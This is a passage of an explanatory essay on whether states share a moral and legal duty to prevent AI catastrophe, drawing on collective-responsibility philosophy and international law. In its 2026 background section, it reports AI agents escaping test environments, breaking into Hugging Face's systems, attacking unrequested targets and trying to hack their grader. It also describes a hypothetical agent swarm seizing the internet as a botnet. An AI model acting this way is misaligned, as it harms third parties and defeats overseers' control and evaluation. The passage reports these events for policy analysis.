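# Whether states share a responsibility to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the case that the danger is overstated

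## The warning and the argument built on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Since 2023, many of the scientists who study it and the executives who sell it have warned that it could do harm on the scale of civilisation, and some of them think it could end human life. Others conclude from this warning that states share a responsibility to act, because such a disaster would cross borders and no country can prevent it alone. Critics reply that the warnings exaggerate the danger, distract from harm AI already does, or serve the companies whose leaders issue them.

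### Terms

A catastrophic risk is a chance of global harm to human life or society from which recovery may be possible. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is therefore not yet evidence that it could cause extinction, and people on both sides of the debate sometimes confuse the two.

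Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can draft a contract, write a program and answer a question in chemistry, while older AI usually did a single job. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. In September 2026, however, President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which extends the term to today's systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

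Most accounts of how AI could cause a disaster involve either misuse or loss of control. In cases of misuse, a person intends the harm and AI supplies the skill. For example, a terrorist with no training in biology might get step-by-step help from an AI system in making and spreading a virus. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In his scenario, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, takes over computers across the internet and links them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control.

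### From one sentence in 2023 to the autumn of 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of initial signatories included more than 100 professors of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a long letter because more people could agree to it.

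In a single sentence, the signatories committed themselves to two claims, that AI carries some risk of human extinction and that reducing this risk should rank high among the world's concerns. They gave no probability or date, and did not say how extinction would come about or who should work to reduce the risk. A "global priority" might be a task for governments, companies, researchers or all of them, so anyone who wants to derive a duty of states from the sentence has to supply the missing steps.

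In 2023 the warning also concerned machines that nobody had yet built. An open letter that spring called for a pause in large AI experiments. Amodei now thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models could not deceive or attack anything in a way worth studying. He returned to the dangers in January 2026 with an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that some of their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). In the more serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts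 AI models. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets that no one had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their performance. He grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social platform X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic knowledge from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His most widely repeated claim was that the people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. The posts reached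 more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon was more careful in a later interview. He had been at Anthropic for four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about the pressure to cut corners as the race tightened. He left before any of his shares in the company had vested. He proposed agreements between laboratories on the pace of development, or a temporary ban on some advances in capability, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with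 our lives*.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the following weekend. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the result. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He argued that a swarm with the same faulty aims and greater capabilities could have caused catastrophic damage, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This forecast is nearer in time than Coxon's and much smaller in scale, because people could recover from a ruined internet, while Coxon was talking about everyone's death.

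Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would prevent such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined an American law that would include speed limits on AI development. He and Coxon agree that the race is dangerous but disagree about how much to slow it.

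Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, all backed the September essay. But Trump rejected a slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September, however, Trump unveiled a White House accord, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed. The signatories accept four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

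### How far advanced AI is unregulated

In December 2026, "unregulated" is a poor description of advanced AI in the European Union (EU) and a somewhat better one in the United States. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, which include assessing and reducing risk if a model poses a systemic risk. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a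 36-person team* (2026). The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, has a convention on AI and human rights that 20 states and the EU have signed. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, and in late October only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In the United States, federal policy on the gravest risks currently relies heavily on promises such as the White House accord. According to the accord's text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech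 giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and Amodei's November outline suggests what a law on frontier AI might contain. In October 2026 three federal agencies also published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions no one instructed them to take, according to a law firm's bulletin, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

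### The argument in four premises

Neither the 2023 statement nor Coxon's posts contain an argument that states have a duty. Amodei comes closer, since his third step is a task for governments, but he presents it as sound policy rather than a duty. The moral argument, in its simplest form, is as follows.

1. Advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. No state can avert that catastrophe alone.
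3. States acting together can reduce the risk.
4. Those who can prevent grave harm at a bearable cost ought to do so.

Therefore states share a duty to act.

Premise 1 makes a factual claim that includes a judgement about how serious the risk is. Seriousness depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so someone who thinks extinction very improbable may still call the risk serious. Experts' estimates of the likelihood differ widely. The premise requires only a risk of catastrophe, not of extinction, so a defender can support it by showing that AI might wreck the world's computer networks or help someone start a pandemic, though the less severe the harm, the less it can justify.

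Premise 2 rests on AI's ability to cause harm across borders, such as through an attack over the internet or an engineered virus. A government can forbid dangerous work at home and still be exposed to a system that a company trained on another continent. The United States is the nearest to an exception. Alberto judges that two American companies dominate the frontier, and Washington could slow both by itself. That would gain time only until developers elsewhere caught up.

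Premise 3 holds only if the size of the risk depends on what people do. Amodei insists that it does and rejects the idea of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether a terrorist can get help from a model depends on the safeguards its makers install and test. People's control of the model depends on how carefully its makers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Governments can influence all of these choices through law. But the premise concerns only what states could achieve together, and the replies from Trump and Xi show that they may do much less.

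Premise 4 is the moral one. Peter Singer, a philosopher who signed the 2023 Statement, made the idea familiar with the case of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. The passer-by ought to wade in, even if it means muddy clothes and someone else may have left the child unattended. This is a forward-looking responsibility, meaning a duty to bring about or prevent something, rather than blame for what has already happened. So one can conclude that governments must act without first proving that any of them has done wrong.

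A defender of the argument also needs to show that the burden of acting is bearable, which the first three premises do not do. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a long delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and the people who died would have a complaint. The burden depends on the measure, and placing inspectors inside a handful of companies is a much smaller one than halting frontier research worldwide. Premise 4 is also about preventing harm, while premise 3 concerns only reducing a risk, so the moral principle has to cover actions that improve the odds without guaranteeing the outcome. Even with both repairs, the conclusion doesn't specify a policy, so two people could accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether to choose audits or Coxon's temporary ban.

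### What the objections attack

The claim that the danger is overstated challenges premise 1. In 2023, sceptics pointed out that AI had repeatedly missed milestones its promoters had forecast, such as self-driving cars, and saw no reason to trust the same people's forecasts of catastrophe. Their objection succeeds if the risk is too small or too speculative to count as serious, even if it is not zero. A smaller risk also reduces the burden that states could reasonably have to bear under premise 4.

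Other critics are concerned with present harms, the damage AI does today. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report on the debate, they think the panic is exaggerated and hides discriminatory algorithms, opaque decisions, deepfakes, concentrated markets and abuses of privacy. Critics from Human Rights Watch made a similar case against the 2023 Statement, urging scientists to work on the known risks. The distraction argument is that attention to AI catastrophe reduces attention or resources for present harms. Someone can accept this argument without rejecting any of the four premises. It challenges the practical conclusion about what governments should do first, since ministers, regulators and newspapers can attend to only so much. It also adds a downside to weigh under premise 4, since people whom AI already harms would suffer from the neglect.

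Critics have questioned the motives behind the warning since the 2023 Statement, when the AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected that the alarm came from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars" into AI companies. A company gains if the public believes its product is powerful enough to end the world, and if lawmakers write rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. On this view, listeners should discount what executives say about the danger, which weakens the testimony behind premise 1. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the same suspicion to the practical conclusion instead. He notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and regards a few unrestrained companies racing for market share as a recipe for the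 worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the industry set the pace.

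## What it means for states to be responsible together

The four premises lead to the conclusion that states share a duty, which could mean two things. Each state might have its own duty, as every driver has a duty to stop at a red light. Or states might have one duty together, like two people who have promised to move a piano. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether groups can have duties, mostly using examples about strangers at accidents. Their answers affect whom we can call on to act, and what a government must still do when others refuse.

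### Blame, duty and a cracked dam

Suppose a large dam stands in a mountain country, upstream of two other countries. The dam is cracking, and in about two years it will burst and flood all three. The repair needs all three countries, because the mountain country controls the site, the second has the only engineers who can do the work, and the third has the money.

Backward-looking responsibility means praise or blame for what someone did or failed to do. If the mountain country skipped maintenance for decades to save money, it is to blame for the cracks. The downstream countries did nothing to cause the damage, but they may still have a forward-looking responsibility to help with the repair. A country that fails in a forward-looking responsibility can later be blamed for that failure. If the third country refuses to pay and the dam bursts, people will rightly blame it for failing in a duty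 it has today.

In *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*, Toni Erskine cites speeches in which two United Nations (UN) secretaries-general held "the international community" responsible. Ban Ki-moon said it had a moral responsibility to stop the bloodshed in Syria, and Kofi Annan called it guilty of "sins of omission" over the genocide in Rwanda. Erskine worries that both men were addressing something that seems unable to decide or act as a unit.

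Duties also differ in who holds them. Each of the three countries can plan an evacuation, and the mountain country can lower the reservoir, whatever the others do, so they hold these duties individually. Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. No country can repair the dam alone, so none has an individual duty to repair it. Perhaps the three have a collective duty, which they hold as a group and can fulfil only together. Or perhaps there is no duty to repair the dam, and each country has a duty to do something else, such as negotiate.

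### Why a single state can have duties

All of this assumes that a country can have duties. Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs and aims was a metaphor. In his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law only means that most workers are. Peter French, who wrote mainly about companies, replied that groups differ. A crowd is "merely a collection of people", while a company has an identity beyond its list of members. The same is true of a state, which still owes the debts its ministers took on long after they have died.

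In *Group Responsibility* (2019), Christian List builds on work with Philip Pettit and defines an agent as something that has some representation of how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue them. Even a thermostat arguably meets this definition, so List adds three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and act on that judgement, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and control the choice. A state with a legislature, a civil service and courts can plausibly meet all three.

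List also discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge for Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that matched the harm. If only individuals can be responsible, some of the responsibility for the disaster appears to be missing. List accepts that such gaps might simply be an unfortunate fact about morality, so he needs the conditions, and not just the gap, to establish whether the company was responsible.

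A better answer to Quinton comes from what Pettit calls a discursive dilemma. Suppose three ministers agree that their country should help repair the dam only if the danger is real and the cost is affordable. The first minister believes both. The second thinks the danger is real but the cost is too high, and the third thinks the cost is affordable but the danger isn't real. If they vote on the two conditions separately, each condition wins a majority and the country helps. If they vote directly on whether to help, the proposal loses by two to one. The ministers hold the same opinions both times, so we cannot predict the government's decision from their opinions alone. Björn Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, uses such dilemmas to argue against the idea that any set of people is an agent whose beliefs are just the members' beliefs put together.

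Erskine lists five features that make an organisation a moral agent:

1. an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities;
2. a way of making decisions that can depart from what some or all members want;
3. the means to carry those decisions out;
4. an identity that lasts over time;
5. a conception of itself as a unit.

She thinks that most states qualify, apart from failed ones, and so do many organisations of states, including the UN. They also need enough independence to do what the duty requires. A small state controlled by a powerful neighbour may lack that, even if it is independent under its constitution. A state's responsibility does not replace that of the people in it. Ministers can still be at fault, and Stephanie Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that the citizens of powerful and wealthy states have duties to make their state more likely to fulfil its duties.

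### Strangers at a collapsed building

Each of the three countries around the dam is an agent, but they have no common government and no rule for settling disagreements. The same is true of the states of the world. Nearly all of them belong to the UN, which does have decision procedures, but a duty of the UN would belong to that organisation rather than to its member states, and the UN is often unable to act. The question is whether states can have a duty together without such a body.

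Virginia Held raised the question about individuals in a 1970 article. In her best-known case, which Erskine retells, three strangers are walking down an isolated street when a small building collapses. A man trapped inside is bleeding from the leg and needs a tourniquet. To reach him, they must move several beams, each of which takes all three of them to move. Any of their plans would save him, but he bleeds to death while they argue about which to follow.

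Held thought that a random collection of people can sometimes be responsible for failing to act. The need must be grave, the people must be able to meet it together but not separately, and what to do must be obvious enough that they can do it without prior discussion. The pedestrians fail this last condition because they disagreed about what to do. Held therefore considered them responsible for failing to adopt some method of deciding, which would have turned them into a group that could act, but not for failing to move the beams.

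Erskine doubts this verdict in the pedestrians' case but finds it more convincing for states. If any plan was better than none, each pedestrian should have gone along with somebody else's, and if they had needed a proper discussion, the man would have died before it ended. International crises usually differ in both respects. The wrong intervention can make matters worse, so governments have good reason to deliberate first, and they often have time to do it. Genocide, for example, tends to follow months of open incitement and stockpiling of weapons, and in the dam example governments have two years.

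### Who holds the duty

In *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of her 2019 book, Collins denies that an unorganised group can have a duty. Her main argument is that only something that can make decisions can have duties, and groups that are not agents cannot make decisions. She supports the first premise by distinguishing fulfilling a duty from merely behaving as it requires. A man who jerks out his hand and happens to stop a friend from stepping in front of a bus has done what duty demands, but on her view he has not fulfilled a duty, because he made no decision.

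Collins thinks it is mistaken to say that humankind has a duty to end the use of fossil fuels, but that the claim still reflects a duty each individual has to act in response to the others with a view to that result. Sometimes this means taking steps to form an organisation, which she calls a collectivisation duty. Once the organisation exists, it has the duty to solve the problem, as she explains in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). At other times people can respond to one another without forming an organisation. On this account the three countries have no duty as a group to repair the dam, but each has a duty to help create a joint authority or some looser arrangement that will get it repaired.

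Gunnar Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, disputes the first premise. A destitute woman who finds a stranger's wallet and never considers keeping it has surely fulfilled her duty not to steal, though she made no decision in the ordinary sense. If Collins loosens "decision" to cover her, it will also cover strangers on a beach who save a swimmer by wading out one after another to form a human chain, without agreeing on any procedure. Björnsson sees promise in the reply that the individuals in the chain respond to the swimmer's need while the group as such may not. But he thinks an unorganised group can at least have a duty that derives from its members' duties, and he counts rich countries' duty to prevent catastrophic climate change as a possible example.

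Anne Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, agrees with Collins that only agents have duties but thinks several agents can hold a duty jointly. In one example, five passers-by come upon a crashed car. Two secure the road, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out. None could have saved him alone, yet they have not become a new agent with its own rules. Schwenkenbecher compares them to a couple who dance together without creating a third being that does the dancing. If the five walk past instead, each is to blame for failing in a duty they held jointly.

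A group's joint duty depends on whether its members can act together, so Schwenkenbecher denies that all human beings have a joint duty to end world poverty. Billions of people cannot form a common goal or find out whether the others will contribute. States can do so more easily because there are fewer than two hundred of them and they have diplomats to communicate for them. But she thinks most global problems are too complex for unorganised groups and need organisations. Her account fits the three countries at the dam more easily than it fits all the world's states.

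Bill Wringe (2014) goes furthest in *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations*. He imagines a starving woman in a failed state whose neighbours are starving too and whose government can do nothing. If she has a right to food, someone must owe it to her, and Wringe concludes that humanity as a whole does, as an "obligation-bearer of last resort". One might object that humanity need not hold this duty because foreign governments could feed her, but Wringe has argued elsewhere that assigning it to other bodies is less satisfactory. He accepts that humanity is not an agent but replies that it could become one if it organised itself. In his view, a group can have an obligation as long as some agents, usually its members, are answerable for whether it does what it should.

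Schwenkenbecher objects that Wringe fails to distinguish the group's duty to solve a problem from the members' duties to make the group capable of solving it. She adds that members can have a duty to found an organisation but not to ensure that it succeeds, because they may be outvoted once it exists. Wringe accepts that the duties are distinct but holds that the group's duty explains the members' duties. Collins's account has no group duty to appeal to, so Wringe complains that she has to assume the duty to organise without explaining it. He argues that if a group must do something that it can do only when organised, each member has a duty to do what it can to help the group organise.

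Erskine takes a position between these two. She studies coalitions of the willing, temporary groups of states that assemble outside any permanent organisation for one purpose, such as stopping a massacre. In her view, such a coalition is not an agent, because it does not last and has no decision procedure that binds its members. But the members can do things together that none could do alone, provided their interests are compatible, they are willing to cooperate and they can deliberate at least informally. That greater ability increases what each of them owes, and states that could form a coalition have a duty to do so. If only existing members had duties, every government would have a reason to stay out.

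Collins (2014), in *Are 'Coalitions of the Willing' Moral Agents?*, objects that Erskine's conditions for agency are too strict. She imagines the United States, Saudi Arabia and Turkey choosing a commander for a joint intervention in Syria. Each prefers its own general but ranks the same compromise candidate second, so they settle on him, and his foreseeably bad orders kill many people. Each government would have chosen someone else, so the decision seems to be the coalition's. States also make many decisions by negotiation, and Erskine still counts them as agents. If Collins is right, governments could create a new bearer of duties by agreeing to keep talking until they reach a consensus, without setting up a treaty organisation.

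Despite their differences, these philosophers can all agree that each capable country must try to get the dam repaired jointly. Whether the three also have a duty as a group matters less for what they should do first than for which duties remain if one of them refuses.

### When partners refuse

Suppose the third country announces that it will not pay. On Schwenkenbecher's account, a member's duty to contribute lasts until that member has reason to believe that the job is done or that others whose help is necessary will not contribute. The announcement may not be reason enough. If the other two countries could persuade the third by talking to it, they have to try, within reasonable limits.

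She also considers the case in which all three countries hold back, each giving the others an excuse. They might even all say "I will if you will" and then wait forever. She adopts Robert Goodin's solution, in which each country makes a second promise: "I will if you will and I will (if you will if I will)". This commits a country to contribute as long as the others' only condition is that it contributes. Once all three have made this promise, every condition is met and they are all bound. A government that offers only the first promise has not done what it should to make the repair possible.

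If persuasion fails, the country no longer has a duty to send engineers, but it must still do the next best thing it can do alone, such as evacuating the valley. Schwenkenbecher's example is a bystander who cannot overpower an attacker without help but can still call the police. In a later chapter, *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents* (2021), she allows that members may sometimes use force to make others comply. Allowing this between states would be dangerous, because a war over the dam could easily kill more people than the flood.

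Wringe holds that when partners are unlikely to act, each member still has a duty to do its part, but a weak one that other duties can outweigh. The second country might have to keep its engineers available in case the third changes its mind, but not if a hospital at home needs them. On Collins's account, each member has a duty from the beginning to take steps towards joint action or to signal that it is willing, and it can still do this if another member refuses. Erskine expects less of states whose potential partners are unwilling to cooperate. But she also gives every state a lasting duty to build and reform permanent organisations, so that the response to the next crisis does not depend on which states happen to be willing.

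### Contributions that seem to make no difference

A government might object that it has no duty to contribute because its own contribution would make no difference. Derek Parfit gave the classic reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether the man died, but it is absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He made a similar point about tiny effects with a case in which many people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply an equally large number of wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man only a drop or so, but together the pints quench everyone's thirst.

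Parfit's cases do not show that everyone who could contribute must do so. Some contributions are superfluous. Schwenkenbecher points out that if eight people are available to lift a table and it takes four, the other four don't need to help and might get in the way. Other contributions are futile because too few people will join in. Petersson imagines a person trapped under a girder that any two people could lift. Causally, every pair of people who failed to lift it was equally involved in the death, including pairs who didn't know anyone was trapped. He would blame only groups that could have helped and knowingly chose not to. Someone in such a group can share responsibility for the result even if they made no separate difference to it.

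So a government that raises this objection must explain why its contribution makes no difference. If the reason is that enough others are already acting, it may be excused, though not if every government relies on the same excuse. If too few others are acting, it must first try to recruit more. The objection fails in the dam example because each country's contribution decides whether the dam is repaired.

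### A duty that everyone can leave to someone else

A different worry is that when everyone shares a duty, no one is bound by it in practice. In *Dangerous duties*, Philip Cunliffe makes this criticism of the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states should protect a population when its own government fails to. He calls it an imperfect duty, meaning here that no specific agent is obliged to fulfil it, so powerful states decide when to act and nobody can hold them to account. When UN members endorsed the principle in 2005, they made the Security Council the only route to military action, which leaves it unclear who must act when the Council will not.

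Erskine replies that sharing a duty does not dilute it. Each state able to contribute has a duty to form a coalition, and if none acts, each is fully to blame. Schwenkenbecher adds that those with the greatest capacity to start joint action have the strongest duty to do so. The richest and best-connected government can't excuse itself by pointing out that other states could have started the effort.

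These replies identify who must begin, but not how many engineers each country must send. Moritz Schulz's *Und was ist meine Rolle?* ("And what is my role?") examines how a group's duty determines what each member must contribute, which principles of fairness have to help settle. Cunliffe's point about power is also still partly right, because strong states will largely judge their own performance until there is a procedure for assigning tasks and checking who has done them. But that is a reason to create such a procedure, as the duty to organise requires.

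### Doing more when others do less

Now suppose that the third country pays only half its share and the other two could cover the rest. Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argued that morality does not require people to do more than they would have to if everyone did their part. It seems unfair that those who do their part should also have to make up for those who don't. But suppose that two children are drowning in Singer's pond and one of the two adults on the bank walks away. Few people would think that the remaining adult has done her share once she saves one child and may leave the other to drown.

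This is unfair to the two countries, but their complaint is against the third, not the families in the valley. They can cover the shortfall and demand repayment later. They have especially strong reason to do so when a partial effort achieves nothing. A food programme with half its budget still feeds people, but a half-repaired dam may burst anyway, so a country that stopped at its fair share might spend its money for no benefit.

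However, both cost and ability limit this responsibility. The fourth premise of the argument requires only what states can do at a bearable cost. Collins, in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, denies that the obligations of states and other collective agents are ever too demanding. She rejects the argument that an obligation is too demanding for a state whenever fulfilling it would be too demanding for its members. Her position is hard to accept, since the citizens pay the taxes and lose the services. States are also limited by what they are able to do. The other two countries can replace the missing money, but if the mountain country closes the site, no extra effort by its neighbours will make up for it.

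In *Filling collective duty gaps* (2017), Collins questions the expression "taking up the slack". It makes sense in an organised group, because the group has a duty and when one member fails to do its part, the others can do it instead. She thinks the expression is a category error when applied to an unorganised group. Members may still have duties to fill the gap, but these need a different explanation, such as what each can do now that the others have failed.

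### The case of AI

The world's nearly two hundred states have no common procedure for deciding how to develop AI, so Collins would deny that they have a duty, as a group, to prevent a catastrophe. The four-premise argument still supports a more modest conclusion, that each state that can contribute has a duty to help create a way for states to decide and act together, and to do what it usefully can alone in the meantime. Wringe would add a duty held by humanity as a whole, but each government would have to do much the same things. The European Union already has common institutions and can hold duties of its own, such as enforcing its AI Act.

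Held's distinction matters here because states disagree about whether to rely on audits, limits on the pace of development or a ban, and some of these measures could backfire. A pause in one country, for example, might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. It is therefore hard to blame governments for failing to carry out a particular plan together, but easier to blame them if they make no serious attempt to find a way of choosing one. Elizabeth Kahn (2018) argues that morality can require agents to work with others as a reasonable precaution against contributing to structural injustice. By the same reasoning, a state whose companies might contribute to a catastrophe may have a duty to start organising with others before any damage occurs.

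In *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2021) sets a further condition that states may not meet in the case of AI. Enough members of the group, deliberating conscientiously, must come to believe that the same joint option is morally best. In her *Commentary for NASSP Award Symposium on 'Getting Our Act Together'*, she accepts that disagreement among reasonable, well-informed and morally motivated people undermines their collective obligation. On this view, if governments honestly disagree about whether to slow AI down, they have no joint duty to do so. They could still have a joint duty to share information about dangerous incidents, if they agree that this is worthwhile. A government that disagrees only because its own companies are ahead could not use its disagreement as an excuse.

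Trump and Xi both rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down. On Schwenkenbecher's account, this is some evidence that two necessary partners will not contribute, but other governments would still have to try persuasion and conditional offers, because Trump and Xi rejected one kind of cooperation, and did so in public. If those efforts fail, each government is obliged to do the best it can without them, such as inspecting the developers on its own territory or protecting its hospitals and power grid from AI-assisted attacks.

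Other states also can't make up for inaction by the United States or China. A country without frontier developers can pay for more safety research or lend inspectors, but it can't impose limits on a company that trains its models in one of those two countries. In this respect, the American and Chinese governments are like the country that controls the site of the dam, and neither can plausibly claim that its contribution makes no difference.

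## What international law already requires of states

If a state breaks a legal duty, and not just a moral one, another state may be able to demand that it change course or pay for the damage. No worldwide treaty limits frontier AI, so any argument that the law already obliges states to prevent an AI catastrophe must rely on older, more general rules. Some come from human rights treaties. Others belong to customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law, which bind governments even if they haven't signed a treaty.

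### A state's own acts and its failure to restrain others

A state is responsible only for its own conduct, so lawyers first ask whether an act counts as the state's own, which they call attribution. The acts of ministries, armies and other state bodies always count, even when officials rely on AI, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility*. A private company's acts generally count only if the state directed or controlled them. If an American company's AI agents escaped its control and shut down hospital computers in Kenya, the attack would probably not be an act of the United States, because the American government had not directed the agents.

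The United States could still be responsible for failing to prevent it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, dealt with both kinds of responsibility after militants stormed the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. It found no proof that the militants were acting for Iran when they broke in, but held Iran responsible because its authorities had done nothing to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation, keeping the hostages became an act of Iran itself.

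Private companies build most frontier AI, so a government that answered only for what it did or directed could escape responsibility by leaving the dangerous work to them. The ICJ addressed a similar problem in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), which answered questions from the UN General Assembly about climate change. The Court said that a state that fails to regulate its companies with due care is responsible for that failure, even if, as some governments had argued, the companies' emissions are not acts of any state. Kenya's complaint would likewise be that Washington failed to supervise the company, not that Washington attacked the hospitals.

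A state's failure to act can come long before the damage. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* distinguishes a state's wrongful use of military AI from its earlier failure to make sure, while developing or buying a system, that the system complies with the law. But a failure to act is unlawful only if the state had a legal duty to act.

### Mines, fumes and harm across borders

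In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines, yet it gave no warning. The judges said that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

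This rule is not limited to the environment, so it is a natural starting point for AI. If American officials learned that a company's agents were attacking Kenyan hospitals and did nothing, the United States would be in much the same position as Albania. But the rule concerns dangers a state knows about, and a forecast that a future model might attack hospitals is not knowledge of an attack. The ICJ also has not decided whether an AI system that nobody directs can commit an "act" under the rule. Governments disagree even about ordinary hacking. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries wrote a similar rule for computer attacks, but listed it among voluntary norms.

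A second rule, the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, is more forward-looking. It grew out of a dispute over a privately owned smelter in Trail, Canada, whose fumes damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury, a standard that is easier to meet for past damage than for predicted damage. In 2010, in a case between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills on a shared river, the ICJ said a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment.

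In the climate opinion, the Court confirmed that this duty can arise before any harm has occurred. The duty applies when there is a risk of significant harm, judged by both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The more likely or severe the harm, the more a state has to do. This seems to cover a small chance of an enormous disaster, but the Court was describing harm to the environment, which in the ordinary sense does not include a hospital's computers.

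### What due diligence involves

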